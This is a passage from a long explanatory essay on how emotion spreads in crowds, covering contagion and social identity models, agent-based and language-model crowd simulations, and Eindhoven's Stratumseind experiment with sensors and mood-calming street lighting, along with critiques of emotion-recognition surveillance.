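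The police response could then make the alarm look accurate. Suppose the system reports anger, officers move in on everyone, and the crowd becomes angrier. The anger score rises, which seems to confirm the first reading and justify sending more officers. This loop can also occur without an automated system. Drury describes a case from the 2011 English riots in which police expected a community to riot because it had a history of hostility towards them. They moved into the area in a way that drew a crowd, then intervened against the crowd, and widespread violence followed. An automated system trained on past events might learn from such a case that the prediction had been correct.

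The danger depends on how the authorities respond to the alarm. A change in street lighting that few people notice is unlikely to unite a crowd. A line of riot police, an AI-equipped police vehicle broadcasting an order for everyone to disperse, or a ban on an entire online group is more likely to seem unfair and aimed at all members. A system based on the ESIM would report particular behaviour in a particular place, so that two officers could go and ask what was wrong. It would also record when the authorities had acted, because a rise in anger just after an intervention may be a reason to stop the intervention.

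## Simulated crowds: from contagion equations to language-model agents

Engineers and event planners use simulated crowds to find out which exits work best in a panic, for example in a railway station, because they can't start a real one. The people in these simulations are agents, simple programs that each have a position, a speed and a destination. Many agents also have an emotion, usually fear or anger, which the program stores as a number. The programmer has to decide what raises or lowers that number when agents meet, which means taking a side in the debate over how emotion spreads.

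Crowd simulations usually model the spread of emotion as contagion. In *Emotion contagion in agent-based simulations of crowds*, van Haeringen, Gerritsen and Hindriks (2022) collected 34 models in which emotion passes directly from one agent to another. They trace the idea to Le Bon and find that his influence is still widespread in current research.

### The ASCRIBE rule

One of the best-known models is ASCRIBE ("agent-based social contagion regarding intentions, beliefs and emotions"). Bosse, Hoogendoorn and colleagues describe it in *Modelling collective decision making in groups and crowds* (2012). They started from research on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when people do something and when they see someone else do it. They interpret this research to mean that seeing a smile prepares the viewer's brain to smile and so produces the same emotion. This idea is close to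 Hatfield's theory of mimicry.

In ASCRIBE, the strength of transfer from one agent to another is the product of three numbers:

γ = ε × α × δ

Here ε is how strongly the sender expresses the emotion, α is the strength of the channel between the two agents, and δ is how open the receiver is. γ is the resulting contagion strength. If ε, α or δ is zero, no emotion passes between the agents.

Most agents have several neighbours. The program adds up the contagion strengths from all of them to get a total, Γ. It also averages the neighbours' emotion levels, giving more weight to those with a higher γ, and this average is q\*. If the receiver's own level is q, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after a short time Δt it becomes:

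new q = q + Γ × (f − q) × Δt

The letter f stands for the level the receiver is moving towards. In the simplest case, which Bosse and colleagues call absorption, f equals q\*, so the receiver drifts towards the average of its neighbours. The full formula adds a second process, amplification:

f = η × [β × (1 − (1 − q\*)(1 − q)) + (1 − β) × q\* × q] + (1 − η) × q\*

The parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the receiver amplifies emotion rather than absorbs it, and β sets the direction, with 1 pushing the emotion up and 0 pushing it down. If two agents both have a fear level of 0.5, neither changes under pure absorption (η = 0). Under full amplification (η = 1) with β at 1, each moves towards 0.75, which is how ASCRIBE produces a spiral of panic even though nothing frightening has happened and neither agent was more afraid than the other.

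In *Simulating Panic Amplification in Crowds via Density-Emotion Interactions*, van Haeringen and Gerritsen (2023) object that Bosse and colleagues support absorption with neuroscience but don't explain what causes amplification. Psychologists usually describe contagion as bringing a group's emotions closer together. That kind of averaging can't make everybody more frightened than the most frightened person was at the start, so the model depends on amplification to produce panic, even though amplification is the part with the least evidence.

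### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much it matters who the neighbours are. Anna and Ben support the home team and Carl supports the visitors. Anna's anger is 0.2, Ben's is 0.3 and Carl's is 0.9. Carl is also more expressive, with an ε of 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the other two. All three have an openness of 0.5. They stand close together, so every channel has a strength of 1. There is no amplification, and each step lasts one unit of time.

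The second column below applies the rule as it stands. The third changes only the channel between rival supporters, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 in both directions.

| | Same channel for everyone | Channel between rivals cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength from Ben to Anna | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strength from Carl to Anna | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| Total strength, Γ | 0.65 | 0.29 |
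| Weighted average of Ben and Carl, q\* | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Anna's anger after one step | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| First step at which her anger passes 0.5 | 1st | 22nd |

If a control room sent officers whenever someone's anger passed 0.5, they would go to Anna almost at once in the first version and much later in the second, perhaps after the match had ended. Carl behaves the same way in both versions, and the difference in timing comes entirely from a number the programmer had to guess.

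Even the second version doesn't produce what the social identity account predicts. Weakening the channel only delays the outcome, because the three keep exchanging anger until they all reach about 0.54, as in the first version. Setting the channel to zero would make Anna ignore Carl. But Carl's celebration can't make her miserable at any setting, because none of the three factors is ever negative.

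Neto and colleagues made a similar change in a version of ASCRIBE. According to van Haeringen and colleagues, channel strength in this version depends on the distance between two agents and on their "group affinity". But Neto and colleagues suggested no values for the affinity, and every agent in their published simulations belonged to the same group.

### Fear scores and infections

Other simulators use cruder rules. Tsai, Fridman and colleagues (2011) designed *ESCAPES* with security officials at Los Angeles International Airport to help them plan and train for evacuations. Each agent's fear is 0, 1 or 2, and more frightened agents move faster. As van Haeringen and colleagues describe the rule, an agent takes on the highest fear level nearby, unless a guard or other authority figure is close, in which case it takes on that figure's low fear level. Contact between ordinary travellers therefore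 never lowers fear. In a simulated terminal with no authority figures, contagion more than doubled the number of collisions.

Tsai and colleagues support this rule by citing research in which some authority figures calmed people during evacuations. But because they wrote the calming effect into ESCAPES, the program can't provide evidence for it. The rule would also make agents calmer when riot police approached, although riot police did not have that effect in Charleroi.

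Epidemic models treat an emotion as something an agent either has or doesn't have. In an SIS model, agents go from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. An SIRS model adds a recovered stage in between, during which agents are temporarily immune. In one common version, infected agents give off "doses" of random size, and a susceptible agent becomes infected once the doses it has recently received add up to more than its threshold. Some models combine infection with a physical cause. *Crowd Behavior Simulation with Emotional Contagion in Unexpected Multi-hazard Situations* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2018) adds the panic an agent gets from nearby fires or explosions to the panic it gets from its neighbours, and uses the total to help steer the agent.

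These assumptions can lead to advice for the police. Van Haeringen and colleagues describe an epidemic model of violent protest by Huang and colleagues, in which an arrest temporarily removes a source of anger from the crowd. Huang and colleagues suggested that police might physically separate susceptible people from pockets of violence or deal with the grievance before it escalates, but acknowledged that their model still needed validation. Under the elaborated social identity model, however, holding back people who have done nothing is one of the likelier ways to anger them, and a simulation in which arrests only remove anger can't represent that risk.

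### Seven seconds on Dam Square

The best-known test of ASCRIBE uses video footage from Dam Square in Amsterdam, where a man began to shout on 4 May 2010 while a large crowd stood in silence to remember the war dead. People ran, and some ended up in hospital with fractures and bruises. Bosse and colleagues traced 35 people in the footage by hand and compared their positions over seven seconds with those of 35 simulated agents.

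With contagion, the agents were on average 54 centimetres from where the real people had been, compared with 66 centimetres without it. An older model by Dirk Helbing and colleagues, which treats pedestrians roughly as particles that attract and repel each other, was off by 59 centimetres, and agents that stood still were off by 87.

Contagion improved the result by only five centimetres over a model without it. Bosse and colleagues had also tuned each agent's top speed to the same footage. They attribute much of the improvement to people behind fences on one side of the square, who stood still for a couple of seconds and then ran. In ASCRIBE, these agents start late because fear takes time to reach them. But people who first look around to work out why others are running would start late too, so the delay fits social appraisal just as well. Channel strength depended only on distance in this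 test, so it did not test whether it mattered who was running.

The test also scored positions rather than feelings. This is common, and van Haeringen, Veltmeijer and Gerritsen (2024) give two reasons in *Empirical Validation of an Agent Based Model of Emotion Contagion*. People generally regard their emotions as private, so researchers can't ethically record them in real-world settings without consent. Reliably tracking the emotions of a large group in uncontrolled conditions is also an unsolved technical problem. These limits are a problem for people who build simulations, and a bigger one for anyone selling a system meant to detect the mood of a crowd in the street.

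### Replacing the equation with a language model

Funda Durupinar, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, had earlier developed the epidemic model with random doses. In July 2026 she published *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, which presents a simulation with no rule for transferring emotion. Instead, each simulated person has a language model that determines how that person reacts to the others.

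Each agent goes through a loop of perception, appraisal and expression about every three and a half seconds. During perception, it can see others up to 8 metres away unless something blocks the view, hear a scream from 20 metres, and register when the crowd is holding it back. The program turns this into a short description in English, for instance of how many people nearby look frightened. During appraisal, the language model receives the description along with the agent's personality, goal, situation, current emotion and last six memories. It returns a new emotional state, scored from −1 to 1 on valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). The model then chooses a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving, which other agents can perceive, although they cannot perceive the emotion itself. Ordinary crowd software handles walking and collisions.

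Durupinar ran five scenarios, mostly with Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The crowds were small, and an agent typically saw between one and three others.

| Scenario | Agents | Who started it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm plaza | 10 | Nobody | Mood stayed mildly pleasant |
| Concert | 14 | One elated agent | Average valence rose from 0.11 to 0.52 |
| Evacuation | 24 | One panicked agent | Average arousal rose from 0.24 to 0.69 |
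| Standing line | 26 | Four panicked agents at one end | Alarm travelled at about 1 metre per second and reached 63% of the line on average |
| Narrow gate | 18 | Up to four angry agents | Most ordinary crowds became more afraid than angry |

The standing line is the clearest case of spread, because its agents had no other reason to be alarmed. When they could perceive each other normally, they were in a state of panic 60% of the time. When Durupinar hid all faces, gestures, sounds and movements, this fell to 9%. It was 48% with sound alone, 31% with gestures alone and only 16% with faces alone. The models' written reasoning suggests that faces had less effect than gestures because the models tended to treat a frightened face as that person's own feeling, but someone shielding themselves or pointing in alarm as evidence of a threat. This looks much more like social appraisal than copying.

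The evacuation result is weaker. Agents with alarmed neighbours became more alarmed, but the effect disappeared once Durupinar compared only moments within the same run and controlled for a general trend over time. All the agents had to escape a building, so the situation itself may have caused most of the increase in alarm.

In a longer version of the evacuation, the share of agents in panic rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at around 22% once they reached safety. An SIS model fitted this curve fairly well, though it couldn't reproduce both the peak and the plateau with one set of values. The program had no infection rule, but the results still looked somewhat like an epidemic. So even if alarm in a real crowd follows an epidemic curve, that doesn't show that people catch it from each other automatically.

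Personality had a very large effect on how often agents panicked. Durupinar left out the panicked agent and gave the crowd only an ambiguous alarm. With average neuroticism at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, agents were in "panic" 30% of the time. At 0.6 the figure was 83%, and at 0.9 it was 92%. But "panic" here means any valence below zero combined with arousal above 0.35, which includes a lot of ordinary unease. In the least neurotic crowd, most of these agents were a bit worried and walked to the exit, and only 4% of readings included any outward sign of alarm.

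Replacing four members of an evacuating crowd with calm, organised agents reduced panic among the rest only from 77% to 69%, even though the calm agents constantly called out reassurance. At the narrow gate, the emotion that spread depended on the crowd's personality. In a crowd of disagreeable agents, four provocateurs raised visible anger from 31% to 54%. In an ordinary crowd, they raised it from 8% to 14%, and fear from 30% to 45%.

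All of this depended on the choice of language model. A wave had formed every time with Gemini, but when Durupinar repeated the standing line with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, no agent outside the original four panicked in 20 runs. The wave failed because the four agents meant to start it showed alarm in only 3% of readings, compared with 98% with Gemini. Gpt-4o-mini's output largely failed to reflect how neurotic they were meant to be. The other agents never saw anything alarming, so the comparison can't show whether they would have caught the panic. A small version of Meta's Llama failed to give usable answers two-thirds of the time, and a larger one was too slow to run a crowd.

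Depending on the model, a planner might conclude that the building needed wider exits or that everyone would stay calm. Durupinar says that the results don't validate a model of human crowds and that nobody should base evacuation design on them alone.

### No contagion rule, but no group either

The simulation has no contagion, but it does not follow the identity account either. Durupinar states that its agents have no representation of group identity or shared norms. The language model is instructed to play one person in a moving crowd, with a personality that stays fixed throughout. In the identity account, the shift from a personal identity to a shared one matters most, so an anxious person and a confident person may behave much alike once both are acting as pilgrims or as England fans.

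The agents also can't tell fellow members from outsiders, so a scream affects them equally whoever it comes from. The England fan in Lisbon who asked whether the others had any pride left could stop them because he was a fellow fan. A calm agent in this simulation has only a loud voice and a reassuring gesture, which may partly explain why four of them achieved so little.

Removing the equation also made the assumptions harder to inspect. Anyone who disagrees with ASCRIBE's rule can find the line and change it, as in the example with Anna. In Durupinar's simulation, the assumptions come from what the language model learned about crowds from its training text, and she warns that it may reproduce stereotypes. Popular writing is full of stampeding mobs, so if the agents panic, the output doesn't reveal whether the model is drawing on how real people behave or how stories portray them.

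Researchers could test the role of identity with a fairly simple experiment, using Durupinar's method to run the same crowd twice with identical personalities and changing only which team each agent supports. If alarm or anger then followed team lines, the language model would at least have reproduced the pattern that Neville and colleagues found in the Science Museum. That wouldn't show that the agents had a social identity in any deeper sense.

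### Do people panic?

People in real emergencies often behave differently from these simulated crowds. After bombs exploded on the London Underground in July 2005, survivors were stuck in dark tunnels with injured strangers, not knowing whether anyone was coming or whether there would be another explosion. Drury and colleagues interviewed survivors and collected their accounts, and found that mutual help was common and selfish behaviour rare. People were afraid, but many said the shared danger had united them. In an epidemic model, so many frightened people in a confined space would be close to ideal conditions for panic.

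Anyone who behaved badly had little reason to say so in these interviews, as in others held after the event. Still, the sources that simulation researchers themselves cite suggest something similar. Tsai and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether panic happens in evacuations at all, but not that people feel fear. They also cite studies in which people lost crucial time because they didn't believe there was an emergency or wanted to find out more first, sometimes despite spoken warnings. Parents look for their children before they look for the exit, even when officials tell them not to. ESCAPES includes both the delays and the families, which makes it more realistic in that respect than many later models with more elaborate emotions.

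People do sometimes push and compete, as some did in the false terrorist alarm and the virtual evacuation. The crowd on Dam Square ran from a man who was only shouting. Cooperation seems to be common but not guaranteed, and less likely when people share no identity or can't tell what is going on.

Crushes are a separate problem, because people can die in one without anyone having behaved selfishly. Van Haeringen and colleagues open their review with a funeral procession in Tehran that ended in many deaths. They attribute the deaths to fear spreading quickly through the crowd, but they also report that the procession was moving through narrow streets, with some side streets closed, when it met another group coming the other way. With nowhere to go, even a calm crowd would have been in danger. Planners who blame panic may try to calm people instead of opening the side streets. They may also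 withhold information for fear of causing panic, which made matters worse in decontamination.

### AI agents among themselves

If language models are to stand in for people, it matters whether they react to hostility as people do. One unusual source of evidence is MoltBook, a site like Reddit where only AI agents can post. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the activity of 148,000 of these agents during the site's first month, from late January to the end of February 2026, and compared it with posts from Reddit.

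They found much less personal conflict in the agents' comments than in people's. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral. But hostile comments were more common in threads that already contained hostility. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. When an early comment was hostile, the share of hostile comments among later ones rose from 11.1% to 25.9%.

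Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but the figures don't establish it. Some subjects provoke arguments throughout a discussion, so the subject may have caused both the hostile post and the hostile comments. A language model also classified the comments, and it may have been more likely to label a comment as conflict if it resembled others already flagged.

The finding that agents avoid conflict is also shaky. Nearly two-thirds of posts on MoltBook received no comments, and replies to replies were very rare, so an insult may have gone unanswered simply because most posts do. The agents also aren't entirely independent of people, since Feng and colleagues cite research that traced many of the site's viral episodes to humans.

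The agents did defend the customs of their communities. When automated posts about trading a digital token flooded the site, 886 posts in other communities discussed the flood. About a third of these were complaints, including some from communities it hadn't reached. This is a little closer to group norms than anything in Durupinar's crowds, but a language model trained on thousands of forums where people complain about spam could produce similar complaints in any setting.

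Agents like these could make a simulated angry online group look too peaceful. Durupinar's neurotic agents have the opposite problem. Language models can evidently produce either a placid or a hysterical crowd, depending on the instructions, so a realistic-looking result is weak evidence of accuracy until someone compares it with real people in the same situation.

### Agents with groups, or no emotions at all

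To improve the simulations, Templeton and colleagues argue for agents that can recognise fellow group members and act accordingly, as the identity account says people do. Such agents should reproduce the slower, closer walking they saw in their field experiments. Anyone can check for this behaviour on video without guessing what the walkers felt.

Adam, Dugdale and Garbay, in *Multi-factor model and simulation of social cohesion and its effect on evacuation*, combine emotions with social norms and mutual knowledge, meaning roughly that agents know what the others know. This resembles the mutual recognition that Drury describes between members of a crowd. Values for these factors are hard to obtain. If a programmer makes members help each other, the simulation only reproduces that assumption, just as Tsai and colleagues' guards calm travellers because they are programmed to. Group labels also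 need to change during a run, because the poll tax marchers and the Underground passengers each became a group only after something had happened to them.

The other approach relies on things a camera can measure, such as density, speed and direction. Helbing's model has no contagion of mental states, yet its results on Dam Square came within five centimetres of ASCRIBE's. Van Haeringen and Gerritsen keep emotion in their model but tie its escalation to crowding. Their agents normally keep 30 centimetres apart, but panicked agents stop doing so and push when blocked, which distresses the agents they push. In their simulations, panic escalated in dense crowds and not in sparser ones. They say further research must show whether this happens in real stampedes. Researchers can look for this pattern more easily than they can test an amplification setting that corresponds to nothing anyone has observed.

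To prevent crushes, organisers may only need to measure behaviour. They can open another gate when density gets too high, whatever the people inside are feeling. These measurements are less useful at a protest, where a crowd that trusts the police and one that is about to fight them could be equally dense and walk at the same slow pace.

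## The Eindhoven street that tried to calm a crowd with light

Eindhoven wanted to measure the mood of a crowd as well as its density. It chose Stratumseind, a street about 250 metres long with some 50 bars, clubs and snack bars. *City Lab Eindhoven*, a project description from CLICKNL, the Dutch innovation network for the creative industries, puts the crowd on a busy day at 20,000 people and violent incidents at around 400 a year. The city hoped to reduce the number of incidents without closing bars or adding police.

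The city also hoped the street would earn more. The legal scholar Maša Galič describes the project in detail in a chapter of van der Sloot and van Schendel's *The Boundaries of Data* (2024). Visitor numbers had dropped since 2010, and the city thought crime and vandalism were the likely reason. Its Stratumseind 2.0 programme, which ran from 2013 to 2018, aimed to bring people back, keep them there longer and get them to spend more, while cutting the cost of policing and medical care. These aims don't always go together, since a street can be lively and profitable and still have plenty of fights.

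### Sensors, alerts and lamps

Between 2015 and 2017, technology companies including Atos and Intel worked with the city and the police on CityPulse, a system for detecting a "bad" atmosphere early enough to prevent trouble. It used cameras that blurred faces, microphones that could locate sounds, a weather station, crime figures, tweets about the street, phone-company data on where visitors came from, and weekly amounts of beer and rubbish.

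Most of this was ordinary measurement, such as head counts and noise levels, and required no AI. The more ambitious software sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral, tracked walking patterns and searched the combined data for anomalies. It could then compare these anomalies with events such as a football match earlier that day.

The CityPulse app could send the police four messages: "nothing wrong", "everything alright", "backup needed" and "high risk situation". Galič couldn't work out how the first two differed. At first, a person had to approve each alert, but the developers intended the finished system to act alone. If the atmosphere seemed bad but not too dangerous, the system could change the colour and pulsing of the street lamps before calling anyone.

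In *Light psychology in the wild*, an article from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, the psychologist Antal Haans describes a simpler system than the one designed. Staff could programme the lamps' colours in advance or adjust them from a command centre in the old courthouse. The Rathenau Instituut's *Data-driven cities* discusses the street's cameras and noise sensors under the heading "Automated decisions", but in CLICKNL's account of the sound cameras, only the alert is automatic. When the software detects an aggressive noise, someone in the control room looks at the video and decides whether to send police.

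### Why light might prevent a fight

The lighting came from a separate project, De-escalate, which ran from 2014 to 2018. The environmental psychologist Yvonne de Kort led it at the university, with Philips as the main industrial partner and money from NWO, the Dutch research funder. A psychiatric care facility was a second test site.

De Kort explained the reasoning in the Intelligent Lighting Institute's *ILI 2014* (2014). During a confrontation, a person's attention narrows to whatever is frustrating them, and they stop considering the other person's point of view or the consequences of their actions. De Kort expected light to influence several parts of this process, so the team planned lighting scenarios that might calm people physically, improve their mood, broaden their attention, make them more sociable or strengthen their self-control.

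In the argument about self-control that Galič describes, darkness makes people feel anonymous, while bright or directed light makes them aware of themselves. Someone who suddenly feels visible may think about their own standards and behave better.

Using brighter street lamps to calm a crowd applies deindividuation theory, so Postmes and Spears's objection to that theory applies here too. If anonymous people mostly follow the norms of the situation, brighter light should help only when the people whose opinion matters to them disapprove of fighting. A young man whose friends are egging him on may fight harder if they can see him.

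In De-escalate's favour, a theory about individual self-control could suit a street of bars better than a protest. A fight between two drunks over a spilled beer may have no group grievance behind it and no police action that provoked it.

Anne Schietecat, one of the project's two doctoral researchers, tested in the laboratory whether people associate light with aggression. She and her colleague Indre Kalinauskaite describe the results in the Intelligent Lighting Institute's *ILI Magazine 2018*. People could associate brightness with aggression when the setting drew attention to activity, with contrasts such as fast and slow, but with calm when it drew attention to good and bad. Participants also judged portraits of the same person differently when the researchers changed the brightness. Because the effect of brightness depended on context, it is hard to choose a lamp setting for a street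 at night.

The city still ended up with a rule for the lighting. Tinus Kanters, the civil servant who managed the living lab, told Amnesty International that the police had always wanted bright white light during the hour with the most fights. He said research had found that such light encouraged aggression, so the lamps were now slightly dimmed and orange, because orange calms people. This is nearly the opposite of putting troublemakers in the spotlight. A device to spread a soothing smell of oranges was still in development.

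### Measuring an atmosphere

During two six-month periods, Kalinauskaite spent several nights a week on the street until the early hours, recording observations on a tablet, once at minus eight degrees. Cursor's *Home Stretch* reports that drunk people swore at her and that one man, who took her for an undercover police officer, opened his jacket to show he was carrying nothing illegal.

Haans found that there were too few fights to test the lamps by counting them, despite the street's reputation, and that the fights always seemed to happen when his students weren't there. Even with 400 incidents a year, a modest effect would be hard to detect. If the lamps reduced violence by 10%, half a year without them would bring about 200 incidents, and half a year with them about 180. But two half-years with identical lighting would differ by 20 or more about a third of the time through chance alone,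 even before considering the weather or the football calendar. A reduction of 30% would probably stand out, but hardly anyone would expect that much from a change of colour.

The researchers also adapted laboratory tests of aggression for a tablet and tried them on visitors. People looked at pictures, imagined themselves as the main character and reported what they felt. Visitors on a night out had little patience for this, and their answers took a long time to code. Neither the answers nor counts of particular behaviours captured what police and bar staff said they could sense before trouble started.

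They called it the atmosphere, and Kalinauskaite studied it. *Atmosphere in an urban nightlife setting* (2018), a paper from the project, defines it as something like a mood that belongs to the setting rather than to any one person. It arises from how people behave towards each other and their surroundings, and then influences what they do next. Atmosphere is broader than collective emotion because it includes noise, crowding and the street itself. It also differs from contagion because it doesn't require people to catch feelings from each other. But the concept doesn't account for group membership, so a single atmosphere for the whole street would average the good mood of one team's supporters with the bad mood of their rivals.

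A fixed list of subjective questions about the atmosphere, answered by trained observers instead of visitors, worked better. According to Cursor, the observers' answers were consistent with each other and correctly predicted when most problems occurred, at around one in the morning. That is encouraging but not a hard test, because anyone who had spent a few weekends there would know that one o'clock was the bad hour and might rate it as tense for that reason. The ratings would be more convincing if they could distinguish a bad Saturday from a quiet one at the same hour.

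### What the lamps changed

In the last field study, the researchers varied the colour of the street lighting and had observers rate the atmosphere. Ratings were better under slightly warmer, redder light. Kalinauskaite and Schietecat call the effects small but statistically significant and give no figures. The effects appeared on two measures, liveliness and how busy the street seemed. Neither measures aggression, and a livelier, busier street isn't necessarily calmer.

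Both researchers call the result preliminary, because they were still developing the method while they tested the lamps. Cursor reports that Kalinauskaite, whose thesis *Atmosphere ON / aggression OFF* (2018) came out of this work, conceded that the result wasn't "rock solid evidence". The ratings may also be biased, because observers standing in the street could presumably see the light's colour. If they liked warm light, they might have rated the street as more pleasant even if nobody on it felt any different.

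*Randomised trial reveals a mismatch between preferences for and hormonal responses* gives some reason to suspect this. It describes a street lighting experiment in a small Central European city. Participants preferred warm light, but the colour made no difference to their mood or to how safe they felt. Their stress hormone levels fell more under cool white light, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The trial didn't test drunk crowds at one in the morning, so it doesn't establish what happened in Eindhoven.

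The same university ran a much stronger test of how light affects a crowd, though it measured where people walked rather than how they felt. At Eindhoven's Glow festival in 2017, about 140,000 visitors walked through an installation where they had to pass a central obstacle on the left or the right. Every three minutes, Alessandro Corbetta, Federico Toschi and their colleagues switched at random between 18 combinations of arrows and uneven lighting, while overhead cameras recorded each person's path. In an early analysis, also in the institute's 2018 magazine, they found that lighting one side more brightly influenced people's choice about as much as arrows did.

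Unlike the Stratumseind project, this experiment used random assignment and measured an outcome that needed no interpretation. It also gained a data point whenever someone walked past, whereas violent incidents happen about once a day.

### No measurable fall in violence

None of this work showed that the lighting reduced violence. Galič writes that De-escalate had no tangible effect on aggressive behaviour, and she quotes Kanters, who had expected to influence the atmosphere, as saying that the effect was "hardly measurable". There were few incidents to count, so the lamps may have had an effect that went undetected.

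Officials and partners sounded more confident. De-escalate won a national safety award, and Cursor's *Eindhoven De-escalate project wins national safety prize* said that interactive lighting "can positively affect people's social perception and behavior". Kanters told Amnesty International that the Thursday night police team had been halved, a saving he said technology had helped make possible. Managers may have cut the team because they trusted the technology or needed the money, so the cut isn't evidence that there were fewer fights.

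After De-escalate ended, the city extended the living lab from Stratumseind to the whole centre under the name City Lab. CLICKNL calls the working method a success but acknowledges that some interventions didn't work. One of the less technological interventions was a redesigned café terrace. Police used to make the owner take the terrace down because aggressive young men threw the furniture about. Designers, criminologists and the owner came up with a raised terrace with large parasols and more expensive drinks. CLICKNL says the prices keep some people away. This may prevent fights more reliably than orange light, though it doesn't calm the people who are excluded.

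### A profile of the street

The project raised the question of whether European data protection law covered it. That law applies to information about identified or reasonably identifiable people. Galič argues that the Stratumseind project worked without identifying anyone, and she calls its method *atmospheric profiling*.

Ordinary profiling puts people into categories. A shop might sort customers into hurried and unhurried ones by how they push their trolleys, and treat each type differently. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as processing personal data if nobody knows the customers' names. One view is that data protection law never applies if the data is anonymous at the start. Another is that applying a profile to a customer requires singling that customer out, which makes the person identifiable for legal purposes. Galič knows of no binding legal decision that confirms the second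 view.

Atmospheric profiling casts doubt on even the second view, because the system assigns its category to the street. Galič imagines a couple quarrelling outside a rock bar. The sensors pick up shouting and breaking glass, CityPulse rates the risk as low, and the lamps begin to pulse slowly. The light falls on everybody there, although the system is reacting to the couple. It does not identify them, and it would work the same way even if nobody ever could.

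She concludes that data protection law probably doesn't cover most of the data from the street. The exceptions are the blurred video and the Wi-Fi tracking, which recorded anonymised identifiers from people's phones. She thinks this is a gap in the law, since a system can affect people without ever identifying them. She suggests that protection might depend on the possible harm to people's rights rather than on whether the data are personal.

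The argument is strongest for the lamps and weaker for an alert that sends police to the street, because officers have to approach particular people. Galič correctly answers that the system can send the alert without identifying anyone, but a visitor whom an officer stops has still been singled out in a fairly ordinary sense. The "high risk" label also covers everyone present, and trouble can grow if officers then treat them all as a threat, as the elaborated social identity model predicts. In earlier comments to Amnesty International, Galič was less sure that individuals were safe from identification, and warned that someone might pick them out of group data on movement and visitor numbers, especially when a city combines several technologies.

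### What visitors were told

When Kanters showed Amnesty International around, there were about 32 sensors in and around the street and no sign telling people about them. He agreed there should be one and said a design was ready. An online register, which few visitors are likely to have checked, listed where each sensor was, what it did and who owned it, but not what happened to the information it collected.

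Kanters said that hardly anyone had objected, with only a single reaction or so on Facebook, and that bar owners had agreed quickly. But people can't object to a sensor they haven't heard of, and Galič argued that the city hadn't given visitors enough information or a real chance to resist. CLICKNL later reported that City Lab had a sounding board of about 40 residents and users, a number Kanters himself considered far too small.

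He also admitted that the city had signed its contract with Philips before it finished writing its privacy principles. Philips then wanted data on crowd numbers, noise and walking patterns, which conflicted with those principles. "We felt like cowboys in the beginning," he said. He told Amnesty International that the Wi-Fi tracker wasn't active yet because the city couldn't anonymise the data well enough, but Galič lists anonymised Wi-Fi data among the information CityPulse collected.

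### Reading feelings from faces

CityPulse blurred the faces in its video, so it couldn't read expressions. The police's own cameras on the street didn't blur faces, but Galič mentions them only as a way to find people after a fight. Other systems try to detect emotion from faces. They find each face in an image, measure features such as the position of the brows and the corners of the mouth, and match the pattern to a label such as "happy" or "angry". They can then average the labels to estimate the crowd's mood.

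Each step can fail. The software may misread an expression in poor light, the expression may not match what the person feels, and even a correct average wouldn't show whether people were feeling something together or only at the same time. Inferring feelings from expressions has attracted the most criticism. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and found that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but less than a third of the time. People also scowl when concentrating or confused, and how they show a feeling varies with culture, situation and person.

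Suppose 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 are angry, and 30% of them, or six, are scowling. If 5% of the other 980 are scowling for some other reason, that adds 49. A camera that recognised every scowl and nothing else would pick out 55 people, of whom about one in nine would be angry. Better software can't fix this, because the error comes from treating a scowl as a sign of anger.

Kanters told Amnesty International that the street's sound sensor couldn't yet distinguish enthusiastic stag parties from fights, and that people move in rather similar ways in both. Engineers were working on software to analyse how people moved their arms and legs. The software might eventually recognise a punch, which is more achievable than recognising anger and probably more useful to the police.

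Researchers can instead ask people how they feel. Tom Bergman of Philips Lighting, who works with de Kort on relaxing light, argues in the institute's 2018 magazine that feeling happy can matter more than what physiological recordings show. Asking also lets people know they are being studied and gives them a chance to refuse. But answers come too slowly for a live alarm, drunk people give poor ones, and people about to start a fight are unlikely to respond.

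Visitor questionnaires may also have failed at Stratumseind because they asked about the wrong thing. An atmosphere can be tense while most people in it are enjoying themselves. It might be better to ask visitors what they expect the people around them to do, since research on how riots spread suggests that these expectations influence whether people join in. Cameras cannot record such expectations directly. Visitors can misjudge each other, as the people queuing to see the Queen's coffin misjudged each other's motives, but mistaken expectations still affect behaviour.

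### Which systems claim to read a mood

Most AI camera systems have a narrower purpose than sensing how a crowd feels, though companies and journalists often describe them as if they could do this. A 2023 French law covering the Paris Olympics let the authorities use software to search video for certain events, such as abandoned objects, dangerous crowding or people moving the wrong way. It didn't allow facial recognition. Such software may give early warning of a crush without estimating emotion.

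Systems that do infer emotion have appeared in more commercial settings. Galič cites a 2017 decision by the Irish data protection authority about advertising technology that supposedly detected viewers' mood, age and gender. The authority considered that such technology didn't process personal data if it identified nobody, so the gap she describes could cover emotion detection as well as street lamps.

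In 2024 *WIRED* reported that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, had tested Amazon's image-analysis software on passengers near ticket barriers. The software estimated their age, gender and emotions, and one document suggested using the results to measure satisfaction and increase advertising revenue. A company involved in the trials said it had dropped the emotion analysis during the tests. Amazon warns in its documentation that the software assesses only how a face looks, not what the person feels.

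Police forces seem more interested in who is in a crowd than in its mood. *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (McConvey, October 2026) reports that Delhi police planned to acquire AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras. Facial recognition compares a face with stored images to identify the person, and doesn't estimate emotion. "AI-equipped" could mean almost anything from counting people to tracking them, so the label isn't evidence that the vans can read a crowd's mood.

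Identifying people avoids the scientific problem with reading emotions, but it can affect a protest more. Officers might come to the square for an hour because of a wrong guess about the crowd's mood, but if they have a list of names, they can visit people at home afterwards, including those who stood quietly at the back.

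## Chat agents designed to shift the mood of an online group

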